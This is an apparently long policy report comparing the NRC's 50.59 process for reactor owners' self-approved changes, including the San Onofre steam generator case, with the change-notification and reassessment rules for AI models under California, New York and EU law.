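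The other reason was that PRA and the safety analysis report cover different sets of accidents. For the report, the owner analyzes a fixed list of accidents to check whether the plant stays within its limits, using pessimistic inputs throughout and typically assuming the worst single equipment failure. A PRA also includes severe accidents that the designers didn't have to plan for, such as ones with several failures at once. The eight criteria refer to the accidents in the report, so a figure for total risk doesn't directly show whether a change meets them. The Commission thought 50.59 would need more fundamental changes before owners could use PRA in it, but left open the possibility of quantitative guidance later.

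### Reactors whose licenses already rest on PRA

For some newer designs, the mismatch is reversed. Developers of reactors not cooled by ordinary water can now follow NEI 18-04, a method for building the license application around a PRA. They estimate how often each chain of events would happen and what dose it would cause, then compare the results with a target. They also use the PRA to sort equipment into classes, from safety-related to needing no special treatment.

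The eight criteria fit such a plant poorly. They depend on a settled list of accidents and set of important equipment, against which an owner can compare a change. Under NEI 18-04, both come largely from the risk calculation. A change to one pump could alter the estimated frequency of many event chains, and the result could move another component into a different class. An owner who asked only whether some listed accident had become more frequent might miss these effects.

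NEI wrote a separate test for these plants, *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024), also known as NEI 22-05. Owners use it, as they would use 50.59, to decide whether a change needs prior approval. The NRC describes it as building on NEI 96-07 and NEI 18-04, so the test presumably relies on the measurements in the plant's license application, namely the estimated frequency and dose of each event chain and the safety class of each component.

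*Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (NRC, June 2026) announced Regulatory Guide 1.261, which endorses the method in NEI 22-05 with some clarifications. The NRC explained that its existing criteria "may not readily apply" to licenses derived so heavily from probabilistic risk assessment. Because a regulatory guide can't override a regulation, an owner who wants to use NEI 22-05 must still ask the NRC for an exemption from 50.59 and propose license conditions that substitute the alternative test.

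A developer can also apply under part 53, a separate set of regulations for commercial nuclear plants, where section 53.1550 covers changes. Its limits on new methods of evaluation are close to those in 50.59, except that it also allows a method the owner can use under an NRC-approved consensus code or standard. Part 53 had no licensees when the NRC published its proposals in July 2026, so nobody has experience with 53.1550 yet.

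### The July 2026 proposal

The July proposals would bring PRA into 50.59 for ordinary reactors too. They are part of the NRC's response to President Trump's May 2025 executive order directing it to revise all its regulations. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, in Power Magazine, counted 17 measures in the 553-page document. The NRC estimates that all the measures together would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

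In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC proposes two changes to 50.59. It argues that the Atomic Energy Act allows them because the Act requires amendments for significant changes and lets the agency decide which changes are significant.

#### Using calculated risk to show that an increase is minimal

A new paragraph, 50.59(e), would let an owner use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. For an ordinary plant, the owner would calculate the change in core damage frequency and large early release frequency. The PRA would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the NRC must have accepted the same model in an earlier application. The owner would also have to preserve safety margins and defense in depth (several independent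 layers of protection). The other six criteria would stay the same.

The NRC argues that PRA has matured since 1999. The agency already uses it in its rules on maintenance and fire protection and in its inspection program. Engineers can also use a PRA to find weaknesses they don't see when they study one accident at a time. To answer the Commission's old objection about different kinds of accidents, the NRC now says that PRA would supplement, rather than replace, the original safety analysis. If a change adds very little to the plant's total risk, an owner could reasonably conclude that the change doesn't undermine that analysis.

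The invented plant above shows where the two tests would differ. Suppose an accident happens once in a thousand years and leads to core damage in one of every 100,000 cases. It contributes 10⁻⁸ a year to the plant's CDF. A change that makes this accident 50% more frequent fails NEI's 10% test but adds only 5 × 10⁻⁹ to the CDF. A different change that raises by 10% the chance that both generators fail passes NEI's test but adds 4 × 10⁻⁷, eighty times as much.

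A regulator who cares about total risk would want to review the generator change but not the first change. Under the proposal, the owner could use PRA to make the first change without approval. But because 50.59(e) is optional, the owner could keep using the old test for the generators and avoid review there too. The new paragraph would let owners make more changes without approval, and it wouldn't require approval for any change that is exempt now.

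The NRC describes how small an increase would have to be only as a "very small, quantifiable increase" and leaves the details to a draft guide, DG-1466. Section 50.46a, proposed in the same package, gives some idea of how the agency sets such limits. It would create alternative rules for emergency core cooling and let an owner make some changes without approval on the basis of calculated risk. Its limits for those changes are ten times lower than for changes that the NRC reviews first. The agency puts the upper limit of a "small" increase in CDF, in the sense of Regulatory Guide 1.174, at about 10⁻⁵. The limits under 50.59(e) could be different.

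Small increases can still add up. If the limit were 10⁻⁷ per change, twenty changes could add 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, a tenth of the invented plant's CDF. That growth is much slower than repeated 10% increases allow for a single accident, but the total has no ceiling unless the NRC sets one. The public and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards raised this problem during an earlier attempt at 50.46a, which the NRC abandoned. They also commented on how "minimal" should be defined and how owners should keep their PRAs up to date. The NRC is now asking whether it should modify or remove that part of 50.46a.

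Another difficulty is that a change in CDF is a single total, so if one modification makes some accidents more likely and others less likely, the effects partly cancel. Unless the guide prevents it, 50.59(e) would allow this offsetting, which the existing test rules out.

#### Changing methods under an approved program

The proposal's other change to 50.59 would affect methods of evaluation. A new section, 50.221, would let owners set up a program for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that a computer code solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results match real measurements. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the results could be. If the NRC had approved the program for a particular method, the owner could replace that method without an amendment, as long as the new one met the program's standards. The same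 would apply under 53.1550.

If the method that lowers the peak pressure in the containment example met those standards, it would no longer need an amendment, and the owner would have twice as much room for later modifications.

The NRC thinks the present restriction discourages owners from using better methods. Many safety analysis reports still rely on methods developed when computers were far slower, and an owner who wants to use a more accurate one has to pay for a review and wait. The agency notes that the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2023 on establishing that a computer model is credible, and that the aviation industry is writing its own standard. The NRC expects the program to help new types of reactor most, because their developers have little operating data when they apply for a license and could improve their methods as measurements come in without returning to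 the agency each time.

The argument against this is that old methods are cautious partly to make up for what their developers didn't know. If a better model removes a pessimistic assumption, it may also remove protection against an error elsewhere in the analysis. The extra 5% of power in NEI's loss-of-coolant example gave this kind of protection. An owner's program would have to catch such cases, which an engineer might miss when comparing a code with experiments.

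#### A higher dose limit, and copying an approved change

Some other measures in the package would affect self-approval without changing the eight criteria. The NRC proposes to raise the control-room dose limit from 5 rem to 10, and higher still for some plants. Raising the limit would allow larger dose increases without prior approval, because the 10% test is based on the margin between the calculated dose and the limit. With a limit of 10 rem, an owner whose calculated dose is 4 rem could add 0.6 rem instead of 0.1, so the ventilation change that raises the dose to 4.5 rem would pass.

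The NRC would also let the owner of a factory-built reactor make a change without a separate amendment if the manufacturer had already obtained an amendment to its manufacturing license for the same change. The owner would have to confirm that the change was consistent with the NRC's reasons for approving it and involved nothing else that needed approval. The NRC would then review a common modification once instead of at every site.

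The NRC gave the public 45 days to comment after publication in the Federal Register. TRTR's *Risk-Informing 10 CFR 50.59 and Allowing Flexibility for Changes to Methods* listed a meeting on the two changes to 50.59 for 5 August. The NRC's chairman expected the Commission to review the rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Should the regulator approve each change, or the way the owner judges it?

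Under the present rule, the NRC reviews a method of evaluation when an owner wants to depart from it. Under 50.221, the NRC says it would shift from evaluating individual models to evaluating the process by which owners establish that models are credible. Owners would then choose the methods themselves.

The proposed 50.59(e) is less of a departure than 50.221, because the NRC would have accepted the owner's PRA model before the owner used it to judge a change. The NRC would know the model, though not every result it produced. Under 50.221, an owner could build a new tool that the NRC had not seen.

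Approving a process saves the most work where owners make many similar changes. But a mistake in the process can affect every later decision, while a mistake in one amendment normally affects only that amendment. Owners also benefit when a calculation comes out low, so the people running the program will feel more pressure toward low results than high ones. The NRC has partly allowed for these risks by rejecting a single general process for all models. It would instead approve a separate process for each method of evaluation, with more demanding checks for models that matter more to safety.

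Much then depends on whether anyone can discover that the process is giving wrong answers. Engineers can check a model of how water flows through a pipe by running an experiment. Core damage frequency (CDF) is much harder to check. If a hundred reactors each had a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, we would expect one accident among them in 500 years, so an estimate that was too low by a factor of three could go unnoticed for generations. Analysts can test parts of the calculation, such as how often generators fail to start, but they can't observe the total, so the regulator has to rely on reviewing the model in advance and inspecting how owners use it.

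## How reliable is a licensee's own judgement?

Reactor owners have screened their own changes for more than sixty years, so there is a record to judge them by. They carry out about 475 screenings and five evaluations a year for the average US reactor, or about 49,000 in total nationwide, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). Only about one screened change in a hundred is therefore evaluated against the eight criteria.

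NRC staff reviewed 12 years of 50.59 decisions and counted 138 findings of mistakes by plant owners, or 11 or 12 a year across the country. All were of low safety significance. The official who ran the NRC's reactor office until 2014 took this as a sign that the process was sound. It may be, but the count would also be low if inspectors missed most mistakes.

### How the NRC checks

A team of NRC inspectors reviews each plant's 50.59 decisions every three years. Under the procedure in force in 2009, the team had about 200 hours to review 6 to 12 evaluations, 12 to 25 changes that the licensee had screened out, and some permanent modifications. Inspectors choose the cases that seem to matter most for safety rather than sampling at random.

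At average rates, a plant with two reactors produces 30 evaluations and about 2,850 screenings between inspectors' visits. The inspectors would see 20% to 40% of the evaluations but less than 1% of the screened-out changes. Choosing the riskiest cases helps, but a mistaken screening can make a risky change look harmless.

Inspectors who disagree with a decision can cite a violation, which the NRC grades by its importance for safety. "White" means low to moderate significance, "green" means very low, and minor violations rank below green. When inspectors agree with a decision, they list the document's number in their report and write little about what they checked.

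The NRC also receives the owner's 24-month summaries and the updates to the safety analysis report. Its project managers are supposed to review each update within 90 days and consider the 50.59 changes at the same time. The NRC Office of the Inspector General looked at 21 recent updates and found that managers had reviewed five on time and had taken more than a year to review nine others. Only two of the reviews mentioned the 50.59 material. Two managers told the investigators they left it out of their reviews. One thought a different headquarters group read it, and the other thought regional inspectors used it for something else.

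### Millstone: refueling outside the safety analysis

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. Before operators move it into a storage pool, the owner has to show that the pool's cooling system can remove that heat. The amount of heat depends on how much fuel they move and how soon after shutdown. At Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut, operators routinely unloaded the whole core, although the safety analysis report assumed that a normal refueling would unload only about a third.

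The NRC recognized the problem in 1995. Thompson (1997) told the commissioners in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (SECY-97-035) that Unit 1's refueling outside its design basis had prompted the agency's review of 50.59.

An owner can get into this position without misjudging any of the eight criteria. If a crew has unloaded the whole core at each refueling for years, doing it again doesn't look like a change, so nobody thinks to screen it. The same thing can happen when equipment degrades and the owner puts off the repair.

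Thompson proposed that if an owner found a mismatch between the plant and its safety analysis report and didn't fix it at the first suitable opportunity, such as the next shutdown that was long enough, the staff would treat the delay as a "de facto change" and expect a prompt 50.59 evaluation. Under the proposal, if the mismatch needed NRC approval, the plant could normally keep running as long as the necessary equipment still worked and the owner applied for an amendment within days. But once the plant had shut down, the owner couldn't restart it until they fixed the mismatch or got approval.

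This works only if someone notices the mismatch, and the safety analysis reports were often unreliable. Thompson admitted that the NRC hadn't enforced the duty to update them in a way that ensured they included every new analysis. If an owner modified a system to meet a new safety requirement but never described it in the report, later changes to that system could fall outside 50.59 altogether. Inspections in 1996 and 1997 found many differences between the reports and the plants.

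Even so, Thompson's overall verdict was favorable. The staff had concerns about only a small share of the situations owners evaluated, and thought owners who followed the industry's manual were highly likely to identify the significant changes. Inspectors had also seen the quality of evaluations improve since owners began using the manual.

The NRC responded to Millstone with stricter enforcement. As Longstreth and colleagues recount, the agency's own Inspector General complained in 1997 that strictly enforcing every requirement had drawn attention to matters of little importance for safety. That same year, Congress's auditors complained that the NRC was tolerating declining performance at some plants. Both complaints could be right, since inspectors who spend their time on minor paperwork have less time for serious problems.

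### San Onofre: the replacement steam generators

Millstone's owner had a practice that didn't match the report. The owner of San Onofre, in southern California, did apply 50.59, to one of the plant's largest components.

In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them, making steam that drives a turbine. The tubes also keep the radioactive water in. The four steam generators at Southern California Edison's two reactors were wearing out, so the company ordered replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, in a project it expected to cost about $680 million.

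In 2006 Edison told the NRC that it would make the replacement under 50.59. The new generators matched the old ones in height and upper diameter, but each weighed 23.6 tons more and had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, a different tube alloy, and redesigned bars to limit vibration. Edison concluded that it needed amendments only for related changes to the technical specifications, such as the rules for inspecting and repairing tubes.

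The company's engineers screened the project and found three changes that needed an evaluation, all to calculation methods. They answered "not applicable" to the first seven criteria and "no" to the eighth. They judged that the physical changes weren't adverse, so they never evaluated the extra tubes or the new bars against the criterion on malfunctions.

NRC specialists who later reviewed the file thought this was a mistake in some cases. Under the guidance, if an owner has to redo an analysis to show that new equipment still meets its requirements, the change counts as adverse and needs a full evaluation. Edison had redone such analyses without evaluating the changes that made them necessary.

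#### The 2009 inspection

The NRC had a chance to object before the first new generator went into service. Three inspectors visited San Onofre in August and September 2009, just before installation began. They reviewed 35 items, including the steam generator file, and reported no problems.

The inspector who took the lead on the file had joined the NRC straight from college and was on roughly his second 50.59 inspection. He spent two or three days on the file. He told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that he searched each chapter of the safety analysis report for "steam generator" and compared the results with the company's list. The NRC warns owners that keyword searches like this can miss indirect effects.

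The investigators compared the same documents and found at least 14 changes in calculation methods that the company's screening hadn't listed. The inspector said he would have expected the screening to list them, and that he would immediately cite a violation if he found such an omission now and the company couldn't justify it.

#### The leak and the closure

On 31 January 2012, operators at Unit 3 detected a leak in a steam generator that had been in service for about 11 months, and shut the reactor down. The company estimated that the release gave a member of the public a dose of 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, 2015).

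The tubes were more worrying. More than 100 in Unit 3 had rubbed against each other, and eight failed pressure tests, so those eight might have burst in some accidents. Unit 2, which was already shut down for refueling, had two tubes with similar wear. The flow of steam and water had made the tubes vibrate at their U-shaped bends. Because of a design error, conditions inside the generators were more severe than the engineers had calculated.

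Edison proposed to restart Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days and then inspect the tubes again. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's process for deciding on a restart was in effect a license amendment, which would normally allow for a public hearing. The following month Edison announced that it would permanently close both reactors, and the Commission later vacated the ruling as moot.

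The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the generators' design, a white finding for Unit 3 and a green one for Unit 2. The only violation it cited under 50.59 was a minor one, for an inadequate written evaluation of a switch between two computer programs.

### Did San Onofre need an amendment?

NRC officials gave different answers. Dapas and colleagues reported that NRC inspectors had found Edison's decision consistent with 50.59. Dapas ran the regional office that had carried out the inspections, and Dean ran the NRC's reactor office, so they were partly assessing their own organizations' work.

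A former deputy head of the regional office told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that Edison should have applied for an amendment. He thought the severe flow conditions and weak tube supports had caused more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. Some of his colleagues agreed. Others thought the new generators had met that criterion but that the NRC should be lenient, since Edison hadn't known about the problem when it made the decision. The acting head of the reactor office said he couldn't tell.

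His uncertainty came from missing records. In 2014 the investigators asked whether Edison should have listed the 14 method changes, and the NRC replied that it didn't have enough information to say. The company may have screened some of them out without keeping a record, as 50.59 allows. If the NRC couldn't reconstruct these decisions for the most closely studied 50.59 case in the country, it would probably struggle to reconstruct decisions about routine changes, such as replacing a valve.

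The minor violation shows how much the specialists could disagree even with the documents in front of them. For some stress calculations, Edison had replaced a program called ANSYS with one called ABAQUS, whose results in sample problems were within 1% of the old ones. A revision of an existing method only has to give essentially the same results, but the NRC must already have approved a new method "for the intended application". The inspectors decided ABAQUS was a new method but accepted it because other plants had used it in similar applications. One inspector later agreed that this reasoning was "probably flawed". The acting head of the reactor office thought the change was only a revision.

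None of this caused the leak, and the criterion on methods couldn't have required approval for the calculation that mattered most. The safety analysis report didn't describe how engineers had modeled the flow of steam and water in the original generators. An inspector on the 2012 team therefore concluded that the company's use of a new flow model couldn't legally count as a departure from the old method.

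The malfunction criterion also depends on good engineering. An engineer whose model predicts that the tubes won't vibrate has no reason to say that vibration has become more likely. The new generators clearly met the criterion given what people knew in 2012, but an honest engineer relying on Edison's 2009 calculations could have said that they didn't.

### Would an amendment review have caught the error?

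A former head of the NRC's regional office thought that an NRC review might have caught the problem at San Onofre. Reviewers would have compared the design with the Standard Review Plan and with other plants, and he thought they would have questioned the void fraction, the share of the flow that is steam instead of water. The acceptance limit at San Onofre was 95%, and no other plant was above 90%. A reviewer could have noticed this outlier without finding the error in the computer model.

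His successor's deputy doubted that a review would have caught the problem. He said that if a company explains which model it used and reports the result, the NRC may accept the result, and its review won't find a mistake inside the model. The acting head of the reactor office also thought a review would have missed it. A deputy executive director thought reviewers could have found it, because an application would have led them to the relevant issues.

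The disagreement is largely about whether the application would have contained anything odd enough for reviewers to question. The unusual acceptance limit suggests it would have, so an amendment review would probably have had a fair chance of catching the problem. But the officials who said reviewers would have seen the problem were speaking after the failure, when everyone knew which number to check.

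Other plants' experience doesn't show whether amendment reviews prevent failures. By 2014, owners had replaced the steam generators at 53 reactors under 50.59 and at six others after an amendment. The only serious failures that NRC officials mentioned were at San Onofre's two units, which were among the 53. Even if amendment reviews made no difference, a failure rate of two in 53 would leave about a four-in-five chance that all six replacements made after an amendment would succeed.

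### Digital controls: redundant channels that fail together

Many reactors were built with analog controls, which owners are replacing with digital ones because spare parts are hard to find. This creates a problem that owners can miss even when they work carefully on each component.

Safety systems often have redundant channels, so that if one fails, another does the job. Suppose a system has two channels, each of which fails once in every thousand times that the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. Now suppose both channels run the same software, and a hidden fault can stop both at once. If *p* is the chance that a channel fails by itself and *c* is the chance of the shared fault, the chance of losing both is roughly

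*p*² + *c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new digital channel is twice as reliable as the old one, so *p* is one in 2,000, and that the shared fault appears once in 100,000 demands. The channels would then fail together about once in 100,000 demands, ten times as often as with the old equipment. Engineers call this a software common cause failure. An engineer who looked at each channel separately would see only an improvement and might screen the change out.

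The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) and the Electric Power Research Institute wrote guidance for digital upgrades in 2002, and the NRC endorsed it with some qualifications. By 2018, NEI had acknowledged that plant owners hadn't applied it consistently or thoroughly. The NRC issued a supplement on how to judge qualitatively the likelihood that a digital upgrade would fail, and NEI drafted a new appendix to its 50.59 manual.

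Under the draft, a failure's likelihood was "sufficiently low" if it was much lower than that of the single failures in the safety analysis report, and comparable to that of common cause failures the report leaves out, such as design flaws and maintenance errors. This is a reasonable standard, but it's hard to apply because nobody can measure the rate of failures that haven't happened yet. The comparison with design flaws is also less reassuring after San Onofre, where a design flaw in the replacement steam generators led to a tube leak.

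NEI and the NRC agreed that a digital change isn't adverse just because it involves software, but the NRC (2018) objected to how the draft presented its examples. Each example considered a single aspect of a change, such as combining two functions, and then concluded that the change "screens out". The NRC wanted each to say instead that the change "does not screen in" for that aspect. Otherwise, an engineer who copied an example might stop after checking one aspect and never consider others, such as the operators' new touch screen.

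The draft also warned that one digital device isn't necessarily an equivalent replacement for another, since it may respond at a different speed or fail in different ways. The same caution would apply when a data center swaps an accelerator for a newer one.

### Should owners still make the first decision?

The best argument for leaving the decision with licensees is the number of changes to review. If an NRC engineer spent one day on each of the 49,000 screenings and evaluations, the agency would need more than 200 people working only on these reviews. They would spend most of their time on minor changes to things like bolts and valve actuators.

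Owners' engineers also know their plants better than a visiting inspector can. That knowledge helps least when the owner buys something new from an outside supplier. At San Onofre, Mitsubishi supplied the flow model, and the NRC's main finding was that Edison hadn't properly verified the design. Edison couldn't tell from its long experience with the old generators whether the new tubes would vibrate.

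Supporters can also point out that the NRC audits these decisions later. This argument is fairly convincing for evaluations, which owners have to document and inspectors sample heavily, but much less so for screening. An audit after installation may also come too late, because by then the owner has spent the money and the equipment is running.

The licensee also benefits from deciding that a change needs no prior approval, because that avoids a review that takes about a year and might lead to a public hearing. At San Onofre, the board that checked the company's evaluations reported to plant management, which wanted the project finished. An inspector is unlikely to look at any particular screening, and if one does and disagrees, the penalty will probably be small.

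This doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. NRC officials disagreed about how much Edison knew. One manager said all the signs were that the company didn't know about the error in its computer code. The former deputy regional head said Edison had known some of the flow calculations looked wrong, and had used engineering judgement to decide the values were acceptable. A conflict of interest has most of its effect on decisions like that one, where the evidence is unclear and one answer is much more convenient.

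Edison also had a very strong reason to get the design right, since it lost both reactors because of bad steam generators. The conflict of interest is therefore less worrying when equipment failure would ruin the owner. The incentive is weaker when other people would bear most of the harm, or when a failure is so unlikely that the managers who approved the change will probably have retired before it happens.

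The former regional head wanted the NRC to stop letting owners decide whether some large changes needed approval, and thought that replacing a major part of the reactor's cooling system was worth the time and effort of an amendment. Dapas and colleagues disagreed, concluding that 50.59 was still adequate for major components because the need for approval depends on how a change affects the basis for the license, and a large change may not affect it at all. They also pointed out that verifying designs is the job of the owner's quality assurance program, not 50.59.

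They chose smaller remedies instead. The NRC would train its inspectors better and remind owners to screen every relevant change to the safety analysis report, without adding inspection hours. It would also flag major modifications that its technical experts might need to inspect before the plant started using them.

The NRC also set out to correct a sentence in NEI's manual that Edison's engineers had quoted, although it hadn't caused the problems in their evaluation. The NRC explained in a December 2016 draft guide that an owner could read the sentence as permission to compare a revised calculation method with the previous revision, when the correct comparison is with the method in the safety analysis report. If each revision lowered a calculated pressure by 2%, an owner might call each one "essentially the same" as the last. After ten revisions, the calculated pressure would be 18% lower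 without the NRC having approved any of them.

These remedies are sensible for the thousands of small changes, where a wrong answer usually does little harm and can be undone. The former regional head has the better argument about a few large changes. Owners replace steam generators perhaps once in a plant's life, so an extra review would add little to the NRC's workload. It would also come before installation, when the owner can still fix a bad design.

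## Which changes already trigger review or notice in AI law and in other industries?

Requiring a review before a company installs new equipment would be unusual in AI regulation. A developer that changes a model today may have to keep a record, publish a report or notify an authority, but it rarely needs a regulator's approval first, and most of the rules don't cover equipment.

### Publishing a report in California and New York

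California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning or other material modification. The example cluster from the start of this reference, which performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

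A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, and may do so on the day of deployment. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines deploying a model as making it available to someone outside the company, so a developer that trains a much more capable model and gives it only to its own staff doesn't have to publish this report. However, a large developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

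California's legislature didn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer therefore writes its own criteria, whereas a reactor owner applies criteria that the NRC wrote. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

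New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers largely modeled the final version on California's law, so it will probably have a similar effect on model changes. Both laws require developers to disclose their changes but not to get state approval for them.

### Notifying the European Commission

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to notify a regulator, and the deadline can come before they finish training. The Act sets special duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text, audio, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the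 most capable models.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires a model's provider, usually its developer, to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The example cluster passes the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days. A developer planning a ninety-day run knows beforehand that the model will cross it, so the two-week deadline could pass before training starts.

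But the developer can keep training after sending it, because the notice isn't a request for permission. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification, and the developer has the extra duties that come with it.

The definition of a general-purpose model in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that trained a very large model purely for internal research could therefore argue that it has nothing to report.

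Hardware matters here only for measuring the training run, so replacing all of a data center's chips doesn't itself trigger a notice. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of these models gives two ways to estimate training compute, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture. A hardware estimate generally works like the earlier calculation for the example cluster, while an architecture estimate generally starts from the size of the model and the amount of data.

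### When does a modified model get a new provider?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that further trains someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission assumes the change is significant when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

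For a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the limit is therefore 10²⁶ FLOP. If the modifier doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. In this example the fallback limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a modifier who knows the original training compute can use thirty times as much compute before becoming a provider.

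This threshold applies only to downstream companies. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original provider builds on its large pre-training run belongs to the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The original provider could double the training compute and still have the same model for this purpose.

That is reasonable for deciding which company is responsible, since the original provider already is. But the one-third figure is a poor test of whether a change is dangerous, because a company could give a model access to a laboratory's equipment without further training, and the compute figure would stay at zero.

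A downstream company that crosses the threshold usually has duties only for its own modification, such as documenting the additional data. But if it modified a model with systemic risk, it takes on all the duties for such models, including notice to the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

### Reassessing a model before releasing the change

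The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers changes made by the original developer. Its safety chapter describes how developers can meet the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. A company that signs it prepares a general safety framework for its models. It also prepares a Model Report for each model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

The company must run light, often automated tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. It could base them on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, or how much computing the model uses to answer a question. For example, a company might test after every additional 10²⁵ FLOP. If the results are worrying, it must examine the model more closely.

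The company also has to carry out a full risk assessment before it first puts the model on the market, and again when certain things change:

- The model's abilities have changed materially or will do so, for example because of further training, new tools or more computing at the time of use.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
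- New evidence suggests that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

The last two can apply even if a signatory has changed nothing. For example, if researchers published a better way to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, the signatory might have to reassess a model whose weights hadn't changed in a year.

When a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the change. But the company makes the assessment itself, and it has five business days after confirming the update to send it to the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission. It could confirm the update on Monday, release the change on Tuesday and send the report the following Monday. The deadline for finishing the assessment and update depends on the release, so it doesn't apply while the company is training or testing a change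 internally.

For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's abilities haven't changed since the last report. Each updated report includes a version number and explains what changed in the report and why. The company must keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release, and hand them over if the AI Office asks.

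The AI Office may still learn of a large run while it's under way. A signatory must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, then share it within five business days. Suppose the developer of the ninety-day run realizes on the third day that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have to notify the Commission by day 17 and confirm its framework by day 45, so the AI Office should have the notification and the framework well before training ends. But the framework describes the company's general procedures and may include little about this run.

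CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, whereas reactor owners must follow 50.59. Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that withdrew would still have to assess and mitigate systemic risk under the Act, but it could show this another way.

### "Substantial modification" of high-risk systems

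The AI Act also has an explicit test for changes to "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to rank job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

The Act defines a later change as a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and the change either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Suppose the seller of hiring software rebuilds it to recommend which employees to dismiss. If the original assessment covered only hiring, this is a new purpose and the system needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires the new assessment even if the system's current user is the only one who will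 use it.

Under the Act's definition, a change counts if compliance "is affected", but Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance. Although the definition is the binding text, a cautious provider might follow the preamble and would then have to reassess many changes that turn out to make no difference. The word "may" caused similar trouble in 50.59 before 1999.

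The preamble gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of such a change, but doesn't mention hardware. If new chips altered the hiring software's results enough to affect its accuracy, the change might well count. The provider would then assess the effect on that one system, but nobody would assess the data center.

A new conformity assessment can be an outside review for some biometric systems. For most other listed uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own work under a procedure called internal control. It must complete the assessment before it supplies the modified system, but it doesn't need anyone else's consent.

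The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". This spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but it also gives them a reason to leave an old design alone even when an update would make it safer. NEI complained of much the same effect at reactors.

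The same regulation covers changes made by a company that may not have the original safety analysis, a problem that would also arise at a rented cluster. If another company modifies a high-risk system enough to become its provider, the first provider must normally supply the technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The first provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A compute license would probably need a similar duty between the cloud company and the developer.

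### What developers have set as their own triggers

Large AI developers also have policies on when to retest a model for dangerous capabilities, and some have been more precise than the law. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods.

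Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer doubles the FLOP in a run and finds a method that needs half as much computation for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. A regulator that counted only FLOP would see only a doubling, and one that counted only chips might see no increase.

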